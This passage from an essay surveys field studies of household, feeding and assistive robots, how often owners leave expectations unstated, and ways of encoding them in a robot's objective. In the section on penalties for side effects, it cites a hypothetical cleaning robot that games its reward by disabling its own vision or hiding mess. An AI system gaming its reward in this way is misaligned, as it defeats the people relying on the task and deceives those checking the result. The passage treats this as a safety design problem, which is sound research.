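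The robot also became involved in family arguments, which nobody had planned for. One mother said it sometimes came over during a quarrel and tried to lighten the mood with a joke. Another, during a dispute about helping with dinner, asked for its views on family cooperation and appreciated the short speech it gave in her support. Xu and colleagues don't report what her son thought, and they acknowledge that their account underrepresents the children.

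Most families were relaxed about privacy, partly because the robot stayed in an agreed area and partly because they already owned devices they considered no better for privacy. Parents in two families did worry that a young child might undress in front of the camera. One parent who worked at home with confidential client information put the robot into privacy mode during the day. The robot also entered this mode by default after the last reminder of the evening and left it before the first one the next morning.

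Some of these families found the system intrusive even though they had volunteered, knew when the robot took pictures and could stop it. They came from a list of people who had already expressed interest, and most had above-average incomes. An average level of concern is of limited use because concern can vary within one home over a day. In the home of the parent with the client files, privacy mattered a great deal during working hours and perhaps very little at dinner.

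*Robots in Family Routines* surveyed 150 parents and found that the importance of a routine was only weakly correlated (about 0.21) with how helpful they thought a robot would be with it. Asking families only which routines matter most would therefore not have produced a good plan for a robot. Studying for tests scored highest for helpfulness, at 3.47 out of 5, followed by limits on screen time and other fun at 3.45. Special bedtime habits such as a good-night kiss scored 1.88. Parents may well have assumed that nobody would build a robot for that, but an engineer who ranked routines by importance alone could end up proposing it.

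### Ten meals with a feeding robot

Eating with a robot arm involves far more small decisions than vacuuming a floor. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* describes a robot that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues built with two men with quadriplegia, the loss of much of the movement and sensation in the trunk and all four limbs. Both men were members of the research team. The first planned to host the robot but died months before the trial, so the second, his friend, took over. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) identifies the friend as Jonathan Ko, who ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days.

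Before the trial, the team and the first of the two men listed 15 things that could go wrong during a meal. The left column below gives five of them, and the right column gives an inference about what a user would probably want in each case.

| What happens | What the user probably wants |
|---|---|
| The user starts coughing | The fork kept well away until it is over |
| Somebody draws the user into a conversation | The bite held back, without having to order it again |
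| The user no longer wants the bite | The fork withdrawn and the food put back |
| The user takes only part of the bite | The rest offered again |
| The robot stops too far from the face | The fork brought closer, but only slightly |

In the first three cases, a camera might show much the same thing, a person who isn't opening their mouth, but each case calls for a different response. Hardly anyone would explain these differences to a human helper, who can hear the cough and the conversation.

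Nanavati and colleagues let users control the meal through an app on their own device, rather than trying to make the robot recognise all 15. They did this because the first of the two men had pointed out that users could deal with many of the problems themselves if they had enough control. The user taps a piece of food in the camera picture, chooses among three outlines that the software suggests, and can pause the arm, send it back or redirect it at any time. In some earlier systems, the robot decided when to move to the next step.

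The team did program some expectations into the robot as force limits. When the arm approaches the face, it stops if it meets more than one newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple. It can use up to 50 newtons to spear food and up to four for other movements. A single limit would have made the robot either dangerous near the mouth or unable to spear firm food such as a carrot.

Using the robot at home revealed further requirements. Ko's needs changed with the meal. According to CREATE's *Assistive feeding robot tested in the real world*, breakfast might be quick, while a customised "rest mode" improved snacks during work. ICT&health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* reports that the team also tried the robot in bed and in low light. It quotes the remark that "there are little variables you don't think about", such as whether the robot is heavy enough to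 tip over a table. The robot's maximum weight therefore depends on the furniture, which a laboratory test of picking up food would not reveal.

Much as in the vacuum studies, the robot does the task but leaves the preparation to people. Nanavati and colleagues aimed for users to eat entire meals independently once somebody else had set up the system, shown them how to use it and cut the food into bite-sized pieces. Because the user can't cut the food, somebody else has to do it before every meal.

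Counting minutes, as with the British vacuums, would miss most of the feeding robot's purpose. For a long time, the first of the two men let only his mother feed him, and he sometimes didn't eat rather than accept help from others. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". A household could spend more time on each meal and still consider the robot a success. Most users in the team's two studies rated it above caregivers for independence and control, although only one of them had used it at home.

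Another feeding robot, FEAST, lets people describe what they want in speech or text, and a language model uses this to change the robot's behaviour. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) summarises its development, which involved 21 people with disabilities and a five-day trial in the homes of two users. The system makes it much easier to carry out a stated wish, but users still have to think of what they want before the robot brings the food to them.

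### Fetching the right cup

The Stretch, made by Hello Robot, has a wheeled base, an upright mast and an arm that extends from the mast. Researchers have taken it into the homes of several people with severe motor impairments. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) lists what such users want to do with it. The list includes scratching an itch and eating, but also carrying a laundry cart for a caregiver, playing poker, and playing indoor basketball with a child. An engineer who assumed that disabled users only want to receive help would miss the last three.

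Every way of controlling the robot also requires particular physical abilities. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, steered a Stretch robot for seven days with a sensor worn on his head. The system in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the head free but relies on spoken commands for part of the work, so Evans could not have used it without changes.

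Yang and colleagues tested their robot control system for 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man. A spinal injury 19 years earlier had left him with no clinically measurable movement or feeling below the injury. Fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists, and software translated these attempts into commands for the robot. He tried the system for five days while the team adjusted it, then used it for seven days without further changes. He used the robot to drink from a cup, wipe surfaces, fetch an energy drink from another room and photograph his aquarium, among other tasks. In the final week, these tasks took between about 2 and 12.5 minutes each.

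The team had to change the design almost immediately. The man's right arm produced less distinct signals than his left, so they reduced its gestures from five to three. He had trouble judging the gripper's distance from objects, so they added two camera views. One day, after a night without sleep, he appeared to miss several of the cues for calibrating the system. A robot controlled by its user's muscles also has to work on that user's bad days, which is easy to overlook when participants come to a laboratory rested and by appointment.

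He also had to adjust to the software. When he asked for help putting a lid on a cup, it mistook the two-coloured cup for the lid, partly because the real lid was outside the camera's view. This mistake was partly why the task took 75 seconds longer than it did without assistance. Over the following sessions, he positioned objects where the camera could see them and learned to say "cup with lid" instead of "cup", and "energy drink" instead of "can".

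Both changes are workarounds, and the second, a change of wording, leaves no physical trace in the home. An engineer who trained the next version on recordings of his requests could wrongly conclude that he likes to call the object an energy drink, when he had only found out that the robot failed if he called it a can. Moving objects into view is preparation, like clearing a floor, and someone with his injury would probably need the robot or another person to do it.

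Yang and colleagues handled one expectation about who decides with a short formula. When the robot drives to another room, planning software proposes a forward speed $v_{\text{nav}}$, and the robot actually moves at

$$v_{\text{out}} = k\,\alpha\,v_{\text{nav}},$$

where $k$ is a fixed scaling factor and $\alpha$ depends on the user's gestures. If the user signals "forward", $\alpha$ takes the strength of that signal. If he only signals a turn, it is 30% of the turning signal, and if he does nothing, it is zero and the robot stays where it is. A signal to go backward overrides the plan completely, and when he and the software disagree about which way to turn, his choice wins. He never has to tell the robot that it shouldn't drive off by itself, because without a gesture it can't.

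But the rule requires him to keep signalling all the way down the hall, and someone who wants a drink while working might prefer to give the order once. The rule suits a user who wants continuous control, but 12 days with one man can't show how many others want that.

The measurements need similar caution. With manual control, he got about 33 seconds faster at the drinking task each day. With automatic alignment, in which the software helps line up the arm with the object, he improved by about 55 seconds a day, and his times varied less. But the team switched alignment on only for the last four days, when he had practised for more than a week. Unlike the Atlanta families, he also had a researcher nearby throughout the study to stop the robot if necessary. The team typically retrained the gesture software twice a day.

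### What recurs in aged care

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots for older people and identifies four practices that improve reliability and acceptance across deployments: scheduling sessions with the robot, giving caregivers quick ways to change its settings, providing a fallback such as a large screen for when speech recognition fails, and recording failures, including unsuccessful docking.

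The homes described above support the last three pieces of advice. Anyone monitoring the docking records would have discovered the Temi's flat batteries on the first day. The advice about scheduling is less certain to apply in private homes, because much of the evidence for it comes from care homes, where staff already organise the day. In one British care home, staff used the humanoid robot Pepper for about an hour a day over three months, mostly with one resident at a time, and their success depended on how easily they could tailor the activities. PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, also seems to work best in planned sessions. Private households have no staff to start a session, and most of the families with a reminder robot couldn't keep to their own timetable for four days.

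Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues draw the same contrast in technical support. A nurse with some training can push a stranded robot back to its charger, but an older person living alone may be unable to bend down and move it, and may wait days for a visitor. The same breakdown is therefore much more serious in a private home, and a robot's good performance in a care home does not show that it can work without staff.

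The review also recommends keeping charging stations out of the paths that people with walking aids use. Owners of robot vacuums mostly put them where visitors wouldn't see the machine, but a dock in the wrong part of the hall can trip someone with a walker, even when the robot isn't running. Researchers may also need to interview different people, since the older person meant to benefit doesn't always operate the robot. Staff may want fewer alarms, relatives may want reassurance, and the resident may not want to be watched.

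### The newest general-purpose robots

By late 2026, robots intended for many chores had begun to reach ordinary households. They include 1X's NEO, Weave's Isaac 1 and GigaAI's SeeLight S1, which is in a 100-robot trial. In San Francisco and parts of Europe, customers can also book a humanoid robot to clean their homes. There appears to be no long-term independent study of households living with any of these robots.

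Company statements and journalists' tests can't fill that gap. A demonstration can show that a robot is able to fold a shirt, and a reporter who spends an afternoon with one can find failures that the company left out, but neither shows what a family expected beforehand or what the family has stopped asking the robot to do by the sixth month. Lack of time would explain part of the gap, because a six-month study that handed out robots in July 2026 would still be running.

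The Stretch studies are probably the closest substitute, because one machine did many jobs among a person's own belongings. They suggest that owners of the new robots will learn which words work and which objects to leave in plain view. They are much less informative about people who could easily do the chore themselves. The man with the aquarium had good reason to spend several minutes getting a drink from a robot, but someone who can walk to the kitchen may stop using it after the first spill.

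Cleaning services also make it harder to infer users' expectations from changes in the home. A family that owns a robot has a reason to raise the couch, because they benefit every time the robot runs. A customer who books a visit has much less reason to, and is more likely to complain or not book again. Because the home would look unchanged, researchers would have to rely on complaints and cancellations, which the companies hold.

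## Estimating how often expectations go unstated

None of the home studies described so far measured how often people leave an expectation unstated. They show that a researcher who visits a few homes will find examples, but an engineer deciding how much effort to put into the problem would want to know what fraction of a household's expectations go unstated. That fraction is hard to estimate because both the unstated expectations and the total are hard to count.

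### Why the fraction is hard to fill in

There is no agreed list of expectations to use as the denominator, so the share that goes unstated depends on how finely a researcher divides them. Suppose a family has told its robot to stay out of the bathroom but has said nothing about the furniture. If "don't damage the furniture" counts as one expectation, the family left half of its expectations unstated. If each of 19 pieces of furniture counts separately, the figure is 95%.

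Expectations that the robot never violates also tend to go unnoticed, as the one about the mirror in Atlanta would have. A count of complaints therefore misses more of them as robots get better, and the owners of a very careful robot would appear to expect almost nothing of it.

The rate also depends on what the robot's controls let owners tell it. An early Roomba had no way to receive an instruction like "mind the lamp", so nearly every expectation about it counts as unstated. A rate close to 100% would therefore reveal little about its owners. The rate is more informative for a robot that accepts zones, schedules or speech, provided that researchers separately report the expectations owners could have told it but didn't.

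### Four substitutes

Without the rate itself, there are four things that researchers can count more easily.

The share of households that adapt their homes measures how many had at least one unmet expectation of the robot that was worth some trouble to them. It doesn't measure how many such expectations each household had, so a family that raised one couch counts the same as one that designed its whole house around the robot.

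The share of households that use a setting shows how many stated a preference. But as the British trial showed, people can leave the schedule empty and still care when the robot runs.

The number of human interventions per run would probably be the best substitute, because someone who lifts a robot off a rug is acting on an expectation at a known time. None of the home studies published such a count. The nearest figure is the share of short runs in the Swiss diaries, since people tended to end those by hand. It is possible to count interventions, though. For *Field Observation Made by Accompanying Robot Vacuum Cleaners*, Matsumoto (2022) visited homes, followed the robots around as they cleaned, and recorded what they touched and what people did. (Residents may well tidy up more carefully when a researcher is walking behind the vacuum.)

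The share of households that stop using the robot includes those that stop for reasons other than disappointment. Of the four British households that were not using one at the last interview, three had stopped because of circumstances such as a house move, and the fourth had never owned one.

The table gives the available counts. The intervals are calculated from them.

| What the researchers counted | Study | Count | Exact 95% interval |
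|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted the garden | Schneiders and colleagues, Danish lawnmower owners | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Removed door sills | Schneiders and colleagues, Danish homes with an indoor robot | at least 5 of 23 | 7% to 44% |
| Used the official app | Schneiders and colleagues, all the Danish households | 24 of 24 | 86% to 100% |
| Used the schedule | Vrain and colleagues, British 30-day trial | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
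| Mentioned supervising the robot | Vrain and colleagues, British 30-day trial | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Runs of 15 minutes or less | Fink and colleagues, Swiss diaries | about 47 of 141 | none, as the runs come from only nine homes |
| Stopped within six months | Fink and colleagues, Swiss households | 2 of 9 | 3% to 60% |
| Not using a robot after 15 to 18 months | Vrain and colleagues, British follow-up | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |

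The two Danish counts of adaptation differ so much largely because the first includes even minor changes to a garden, while the second covers only one indoor job. The share of households that use the app also depends on definition, and could be almost all or a minority depending on how much use is required. All 24 Danish households used the app, but in Britain, where the researchers had asked everyone to install it, most households hardly opened it.

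All four substitutes probably miss many unstated expectations. An unstated expectation leads to a visible workaround only if the robot violates it and somebody is then willing and able to change something. If robots violated half of the unstated expectations, and people changed something after half of those violations, a researcher who found every workaround would still have found only a quarter of the unstated expectations.

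### What 13 out of 13 can show

A perfect score from 13 households sounds conclusive, but it is compatible with quite a few owners doing nothing. If a share $p$ of all owners adapt their gardens, the chance that 13 owners picked at random have all done so is $p^{13}$. The exact interval ends at the share for which that chance is 2.5%:

$$p^{13} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/13} \approx 0.75.$$

If fewer than three-quarters of all owners adapted their gardens, it would be surprising to find that all 13 owners in a sample had, but if 80% did, it would be unusual but not remarkable.

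For the one British household that used the schedule, the upper limit is the share at which a random group of ten would include at most one such household only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{10} + 10p(1-p)^9 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.445.$$

The lower limit is about 0.25%. If that share of all households scheduled their robots, a group of this size would have a 2.5% chance of including at least one that did. The trial is therefore consistent with a true share as low as one household in 400 or as high as nearly half. An engineer could reasonably conclude that many owners leave the schedule empty, but not that hardly anyone uses it.

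Even these wide intervals are too confident, because they assume that the researchers drew households at random. The Danish team's use of Facebook groups for robot owners, for example, probably favoured people who had adapted their gardens and kept the mower. Let $\theta$ be the true share of buyers who adapt their gardens, and suppose that they are $r$ times as likely as the others to end up in the study. The share among participants is then

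$$\frac{r\theta}{r\theta + (1-\theta)}.$$

With $\theta = 60\%$ and $r = 5$, this comes to 88%, and a group of 13 would score 13 out of 13 about one time in five. Moderately lopsided recruitment could therefore easily hide a true share of 60%, which is well outside the calculated interval, and the actual value of $r$ is unknown.

Vrain and colleagues chose their ten households from 35 that had answered a survey, all of them already members of a project for trying out digital technology. They deliberately picked households that differed in family type, cleaning habits and experience of automation. This is a sensible way to find varied behaviour, but it doesn't make the ten representative of the country. People who join such a project are probably keener on settings than most, so the true share of schedulers could be lower than one in ten. One participant also admitted making much more effort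 during the trial than afterwards.

### Larger counts

More participants would narrow the intervals without necessarily removing the bias. The survey of 379 Roomba owners by Sung, Grinter and colleagues has a margin of error of at most about five percentage points, but Schneiders and colleagues note that over 90% of the respondents had a university degree. About half of the respondents lived with pets, according to Fink and colleagues. A questionnaire also covers only the expectations its writers thought of, so it can't reveal any others.

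*The Effects of Time-Saving Technology Use on Household Time Allocation* (Komatsu, 2026) uses a Japanese panel survey that selects its participants at random, so it doesn't rely on robot enthusiasts. Between 2019 and 2022 the survey asked whether people used a robot vacuum, and 7.8% of the answers in the main sample were yes. Komatsu compared changes in housework among people who started or stopped using a robot with changes among everyone else, which cancels out lasting differences between people, such as how much they care about clean floors. Using a robot was associated with 1.9 to 2.8 fewer hours of housework a week, depending on which other factors were controlled for, but not with more sleep. Among married women the reduction in housework was 3.1 to 4.7 hours.

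Those savings look too large to come from the robot alone. The British households spent 52 minutes a week cleaning floors before getting robots, so a robot vacuum couldn't have saved them two hours. Japanese households may clean their floors more, and the smallest estimate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 3.1 hours, and the lower end is not far from the 24 minutes saved in Britain. But people may also get a robot when something else in their lives is changing, and Komatsu acknowledges that the method can't fully correct for that.

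The survey combines the time spent on cooking, laundry, shopping and cleaning, which is the bigger problem for estimating unstated expectations. If people spent ten more minutes clearing the floor and an hour less vacuuming it, the data would show only the 50 minutes saved, not the extra ten minutes where an expectation about effort would appear.

A randomised trial deals better with other changes in people's lives, because chance decides who gets a robot. In *Studies on Substitution between Time and Energy in Household Sector*, Yamagami and Mizobuchi describe a trial in the Kansai region of Japan in which they gave robot vacuums to 50 households and compared them after a month with 250 that received none. In their provisional analysis, the robots cut electricity use by about 5%. According to Komatsu, the analysis published in 2024 found an increase of 1.83% instead, as people spent less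 time cleaning and more on other things at home, such as meals and rest. Because the effect changed direction between the two analyses, it supports few firm conclusions.

The trial measured time and electricity, not expectations, and it lasted one month, well within the period when a new robot is still interesting. Its design is more useful here than its results. If researchers recorded tidying in both groups, the difference would show how much of it people did because of the robot, which Verne couldn't determine for her own garden.

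Manufacturers can collect counts on a much larger scale, since a connected robot can record when it gets stuck and when somebody ends a run early. These records miss any violated expectation that doesn't interrupt the robot. If a vacuum scratches a speaker and keeps going, its log shows a run with no problems. Logs can also cover only a short period. In the British trial, the app kept details of individual runs for only about two weeks in most households.

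Buyers often explain in product reviews what annoyed them, but nobody knows how many others had the same experience and wrote nothing. A thousand complaints about rug fringes would show that many owners expect a robot to handle them, but not what share of owners expect this, or what share could have told the robot and didn't.

### Where researchers can count requirements

Unstated expectations are easier to count in written instructions to language models, because researchers can list the requirements, leave some out of the instructions, and check every answer against the full list. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Prompts Don't Say* for explaining computer code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions.

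The team collected candidate requirements from real prompts (the written instructions that developers give a model), from a language model asked to imagine what could go wrong, and from errors in actual outputs. Three people marked the requirements they considered important, and the team kept 20 per task that at least one of them had marked. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the 20 and left out the rest, in rotation, so that every requirement was stated equally often. Scripts or a language model checked the answers. In a sample that the team also checked by hand, the model's verdicts matched people's 95.6% of the time.

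In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement reliably, meaning in at least 98% of answers. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather.

The 41.1% measures how often models fill the gap when a requirement goes unstated. Neither it nor the remaining 58.9% shows how often people leave things unsaid, because the researchers set that rate at exactly half for this experiment. The measure is strict, since a model that met a requirement in 97 answers out of 100 would count as failing. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest of them filled the most gaps, so current models would probably score higher.

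It is also still unclear what the denominator should be. Yang and colleagues say that no task has a fixed set of requirements, because developers and situations differ. They chose 20 plausible ones, and a different 20 would have given a different percentage.

In the same study, when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, almost twice the share for stated ones. Robot owners who rely on a default they never asked for might face the same risk with a software update. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because the models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama model. A home robot that runs on a language model may have similar trouble with a long list of house rules,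 whereas adding a virtual wall to an ordinary robot vacuum doesn't weaken the existing ones.

The method transfers to homes better than the percentages do. Researchers could fix a list of expectations, find out which ones an owner told the robot, and score the two groups separately. The difficulty with conditional requirements probably carries over too, because "don't vacuum when somebody has come off a night shift" has a similar form to "mention the weather if it matters". But Yang and colleagues could run their models more than 1.5 million times, and no one will run that many trials with a household robot. Their annotators also judged what was important for a task in general, whereas family members judge what matters in their own home and may disagree about it. They can also work around the robot's failures, for example by moving a chair, without mentioning them to anyone.

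### A study that would measure the rate

A study that combines the useful parts of this work would run for six months and use one model of robot. The robot would accept spoken instructions as well as zones and schedules, so that owners have a real opportunity to say what they want.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would publish a list of about 40 expectations taken from the existing field studies. The list would cover all six kinds and word every item at the same level of detail, so "leaves cables alone" would be one item, however many cables there were. It would include a few decoys that hardly anyone should care about, such as starting every run in the same direction, to catch people who agree with everything.

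Each household would first describe in its own words what it wanted from the robot, and then set the robot up without help. Half of the households, chosen at random, would go through the list before the robot arrived, and the other half only at the end. Reading the list may itself prompt people to tell the robot more, and comparing the halves would show by how much. For each household, the rate is

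$$u = \frac{\text{expectations it holds but has not told the robot}}{\text{expectations it holds}}.$$

The researchers could use the opening interview to split the top line further, into wishes people volunteered to a researcher but not to the robot and wishes they recognised only when they saw them written down.

The robot would log every stop, rescue and early end to a run, and residents would press a button on their phones when they did something for it that it couldn't detect, such as folding up a rug. After each intervention, an interviewer would spend two minutes asking what the person had done, what would have happened otherwise, whether they had thought of it before, and whether they had tried to tell the robot. For chores repeated before every run, one interview and a running count would be enough. Participants in Atlanta said they would have found logging invasive, and Fink and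 colleagues avoided it because they thought it would make the setting unnatural, so the log should contain no pictures or sound. A small group of households with a log but no interviews would show whether the questions were changing people's behaviour.

These interviews would also test the list. Suppose they turn up 30 different expectations, of which 24 are among the 40 listed. If the list and the interviews were independent samples of the same expectations, the total number could be estimated in the way biologists estimate a fish population from two catches:

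$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

The list and the interviews together would contain 46 of the estimated 50 or so expectations, leaving about four that nobody had found. The true total would probably be higher, because expectations that are easy to notice are likely to appear in both sources. Still, this would be the first rough measure of how many expectations are missing from the denominator.

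For shares of households, such as the share that uses the schedule, a margin of five points either way requires about 385 homes:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 385.$$

If a fifth of the participants dropped out, the researchers would need to start with about 480. They should recruit them from a random sample of addresses, as a national survey does. When people decline to take part, the researchers should ask them a few questions at the door, because people who would never let a robot into their home also have expectations.

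Estimating the rate $u$ takes fewer homes, since each one provides many answers. Answers from the same home partly overlap, because a person who doesn't mention cables may not mention rugs either. If a household holds 25 of the listed expectations and the correlation between its answers is 0.2, the required number of answers rises by a factor of $1 + 24 \times 0.2 = 5.8$, to about 2,230, which 90 homes would supply. A team that could afford 90 robots but not 480 could therefore still measure $u$ to within about five points, but its figures for adapting the home or giving up the robot would be uncertain by about ten.

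## Writing unstated expectations into a robot's objective

An engineer who has found an expectation still has to put it in a form that changes what the robot does. Suppose a robot vacuum can choose between two routes. Plan A cleans 95 units of floor but has a 10% chance of dragging a lamp cable. Plan B keeps away from the cable and cleans 85 units with no such risk. If the objective counts only clean floor, the robot picks A. If the objective also subtracts a cost $c$ for dragging the cable, the expected scores are

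$$A = 95 - 0.1c, \qquad B = 85,$$

and B wins once $c$ is greater than 100.

If the whole floor measures 100 units, the break-even cost is one complete cleaning. Most owners would probably skip a cleaning to save a lamp, so the engineer can choose B without knowing exactly what the lamp is worth to them. The engineer does need a fair estimate of the risk. At a 1% chance of an accident, the break-even cost rises to 1,000, and A may well be the better plan. (A 10% risk also adds up quickly. A household that ran plan A every day would have its cable dragged about three times a month.)

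### Limits, costs, conditions and decision rights

A cost is only one of four forms that an expectation can take in an objective.

A hard limit rules out every plan that breaks it. If the robot may not accept more than a 5% chance of dragging a cable, it cannot choose plan A, however much floor that plan cleans. Limits suit severe harms that the robot can detect and that nobody would accept for the sake of a cleaner floor. The feeding robot's one-newton limit near the face is a good example. But a limit can be too strict. Hardly any route through a real home is free of risk, so a robot with a limit of 0% might never leave its charger. Two limits can also conflict, for instance if the robot must not enter a bedroom where somebody is asleep but must return to a charger in that bedroom.

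A weighted cost suits mild, frequent harms, such as scuffs on a skirting board or a few minutes of someone's time. But a large enough gain can outweigh any cost. With $c = 150$, a 10% risk of dragging the cable has an expected cost of 15, so the robot refuses that risk when it would gain ten extra units of floor but accepts it when it would gain sixteen.

A condition limits when the robot may do something. Noise is the obvious case because people object to it only at some times. Conditions go wrong when the robot checks an easier substitute for what people care about, such as the time of day instead of whether anyone is asleep. A busy household can also set so many conditions that they are never all true at once.

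A decision right leaves the choice to a person. It suits questions whose answer varies or depends on taste, such as whether the robot may enter a painting room. One woman in the Swiss study felt that the robot disturbed the mood there. A decision right works badly if that person is out or tired of deciding, or if somebody else has the app.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* classifies side effects by severity and avoidability, among other things. Both help in choosing whether to write an expectation as a hard limit or a penalty. For example, a robot may dirty a rug by pushing a box over it. If there is no other way across the room, a hard limit would prevent the robot from doing the job, while a penalty would let it do the job and keep the dirt to a minimum.

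Whether the task or the constraint on side effects comes first also matters. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts two arrangements. In the first, the robot puts its task first and reduces side effects only within a slack, an allowed loss of performance. With a slack of ten units, the vacuum could switch from plan A to plan B, but with a slack of five it would have to stay with A, however valuable the lamp. In the second, the robot puts the constraint first and pursues its task within it, so it would take plan B even if B cleaned only 20 units. The first arrangement seems right for minor damage such as scuffs, and the second for injuries such as hurt fingers.

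The table lists suggested forms for writing some of the expectations from the home studies and accidents into a robot's objective. These forms are judgements and do not come from those sources.

| Expectation | Suggested form | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pull the lamp down | Weighted cost | The weight is too low for a lamp somebody loves |
| Stop if hair is caught in the brush | Hard limit | The robot also stops at every rug fringe |
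| Clean under the couch | Weighted gain | The robot wedges itself in for the last few units |
| Don't wake anybody | Condition | The robot goes by the clock, and somebody works nights |
| Don't make people clear the floor | Weighted cost per minute of their time | The robot avoids the untidy rooms, which need it most |
| Don't let strangers see inside | Hard limit | The rule also blocks the owner who checks from work |
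| Stay out of the painting room | Decision right | The person with the app decides instead of the painter |

### Penalties for changing things

The engineer can fill in such a table only for expectations that someone has already identified. Much of the formal work since 2016 has been on ways to protect things nobody listed.

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. It should throw out stray candy wrappers but set stray phones aside, and it shouldn't experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A rule for each of these cases would leave others uncovered, so for side effects Amodei and colleagues consider penalising any change to the environment.

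The simplest penalty measures how far the room has moved from its starting state. A robot with this penalty would resist every change, including those that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still isn't always harmless, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer also has to decide what counts as change. A spinning fan is constant if the robot records only that it is on, but constantly changing if the robot records the position of its blades.

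*AI Safety Gridworlds* turned the problem into a small test, in which an agent has to push a box out of its way and should avoid moves that it can't reverse. A later method, attainable utility preservation, measures change by what the robot could still achieve afterwards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which still builds on the idea, gives the penalty for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ as

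$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0) \right|.$$

Here $a_0$ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing, and $Q_i$ is the best score the robot could still get on the $i$-th of several auxiliary goals. Suppose one goal is to be able to reach every room. If a lamp falls across a doorway and that score drops from 10 to 4, the penalty is 6. Gains count as well as losses, so the robot would also incur a penalty for cutting the tassels off a rug if that made it easier to get around.

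*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that such methods protect the agent's own options. For example, if the lamp falls behind the couch, where the vacuum never goes, the robot can still do everything it could do before, so the penalty is zero unless one of the auxiliary goals involves the lamp. The designer could add such a goal, but would then be listing the user's expectations one by one again.

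### Treating the written objective as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the reward function that an engineer writes as imperfect evidence about what the engineer wants. The robot interprets the function in light of the situations the engineer had in mind when writing it.

Their example is an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, to which her reward function gives no sensible value. A literal robot drives in. The alternative is for the robot to ask which true objectives would have led Alice to write what she wrote. The model assumes that

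$$P(\text{written objective} \mid \text{true objective}) \propto e^{\beta V},$$

where $V$ is how well, by the true objective, the robot would behave in Alice's test environment if it followed the written one. The number $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at writing objectives. There was no lava in the test environment, so an objective that forbids lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. What she wrote therefore gives no reason to prefer either.

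Now suppose that an engineer tested the vacuum in a laboratory without cables. The robot might assign equal probability to a penalty of 0 and a penalty of 150 for dragging a cable. Plan A would then be worth either 95 or 80, and plan B would be worth 85 in both cases. Plan A still has the higher average, at 87.5. Uncertainty about the penalty is therefore not enough to protect the lamp, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine it with risk-averse planning. A robot that compares the plans' worst cases picks B, because 85 is more than 80.

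In tests on small simulated maps, the robot avoided the lava. The method would be harder to use in a home, where nearly everything is new to a robot from a laboratory. A robot that avoided every unfamiliar object might clean very little. The reasoning can also mislead the robot. If the laboratory contained loose cables and the engineer gave them no weight, the robot should infer that cables don't matter, even if the engineer forgot about them.

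Two follow-ups extend the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate objective for each environment and then combines them, which is easier than writing one objective to cover everything. An engineer could write one for a home with fringed rugs and another for a home with a toddler. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true objectives can differ from the set a designer can write down. For example, a robot vacuum's owner may care about cables but only be able to draw zones on a map.

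A recent successor, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), presents a method for finding gaps in what a person has taught a robot. In its example, somebody shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, steering carefully around a laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot uses the statistical spread of the demonstrations to infer which features the teacher neglected. It stays confident about the laptop and uncertain about the person, and it ignores an apple that a language model has classified as irrelevant. In simulation, starting from this belief improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. But the robot can detect that a teacher neglected the distance to a person only if somebody has already included that distance in its list of candidate features.

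### An objective as an incomplete contract

Perhaps no objective can be complete, however carefully people write it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare objectives with contracts, which economists and lawyers have long considered impossible to complete in most cases. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't think of every case, describing the cases they do think of takes time, and some terms are impossible to check.

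Incomplete contracts still work because the surrounding society fills the gaps. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract never mentioned vases, because they know that breaking it would lead to blame, lost work or at least embarrassment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots that can predict what a community would condemn and count it as a penalty. They don't propose giving a robot a fixed list of norms, because norms depend on context. People might forgive a broken vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, but perhaps not if the vase was sacred.

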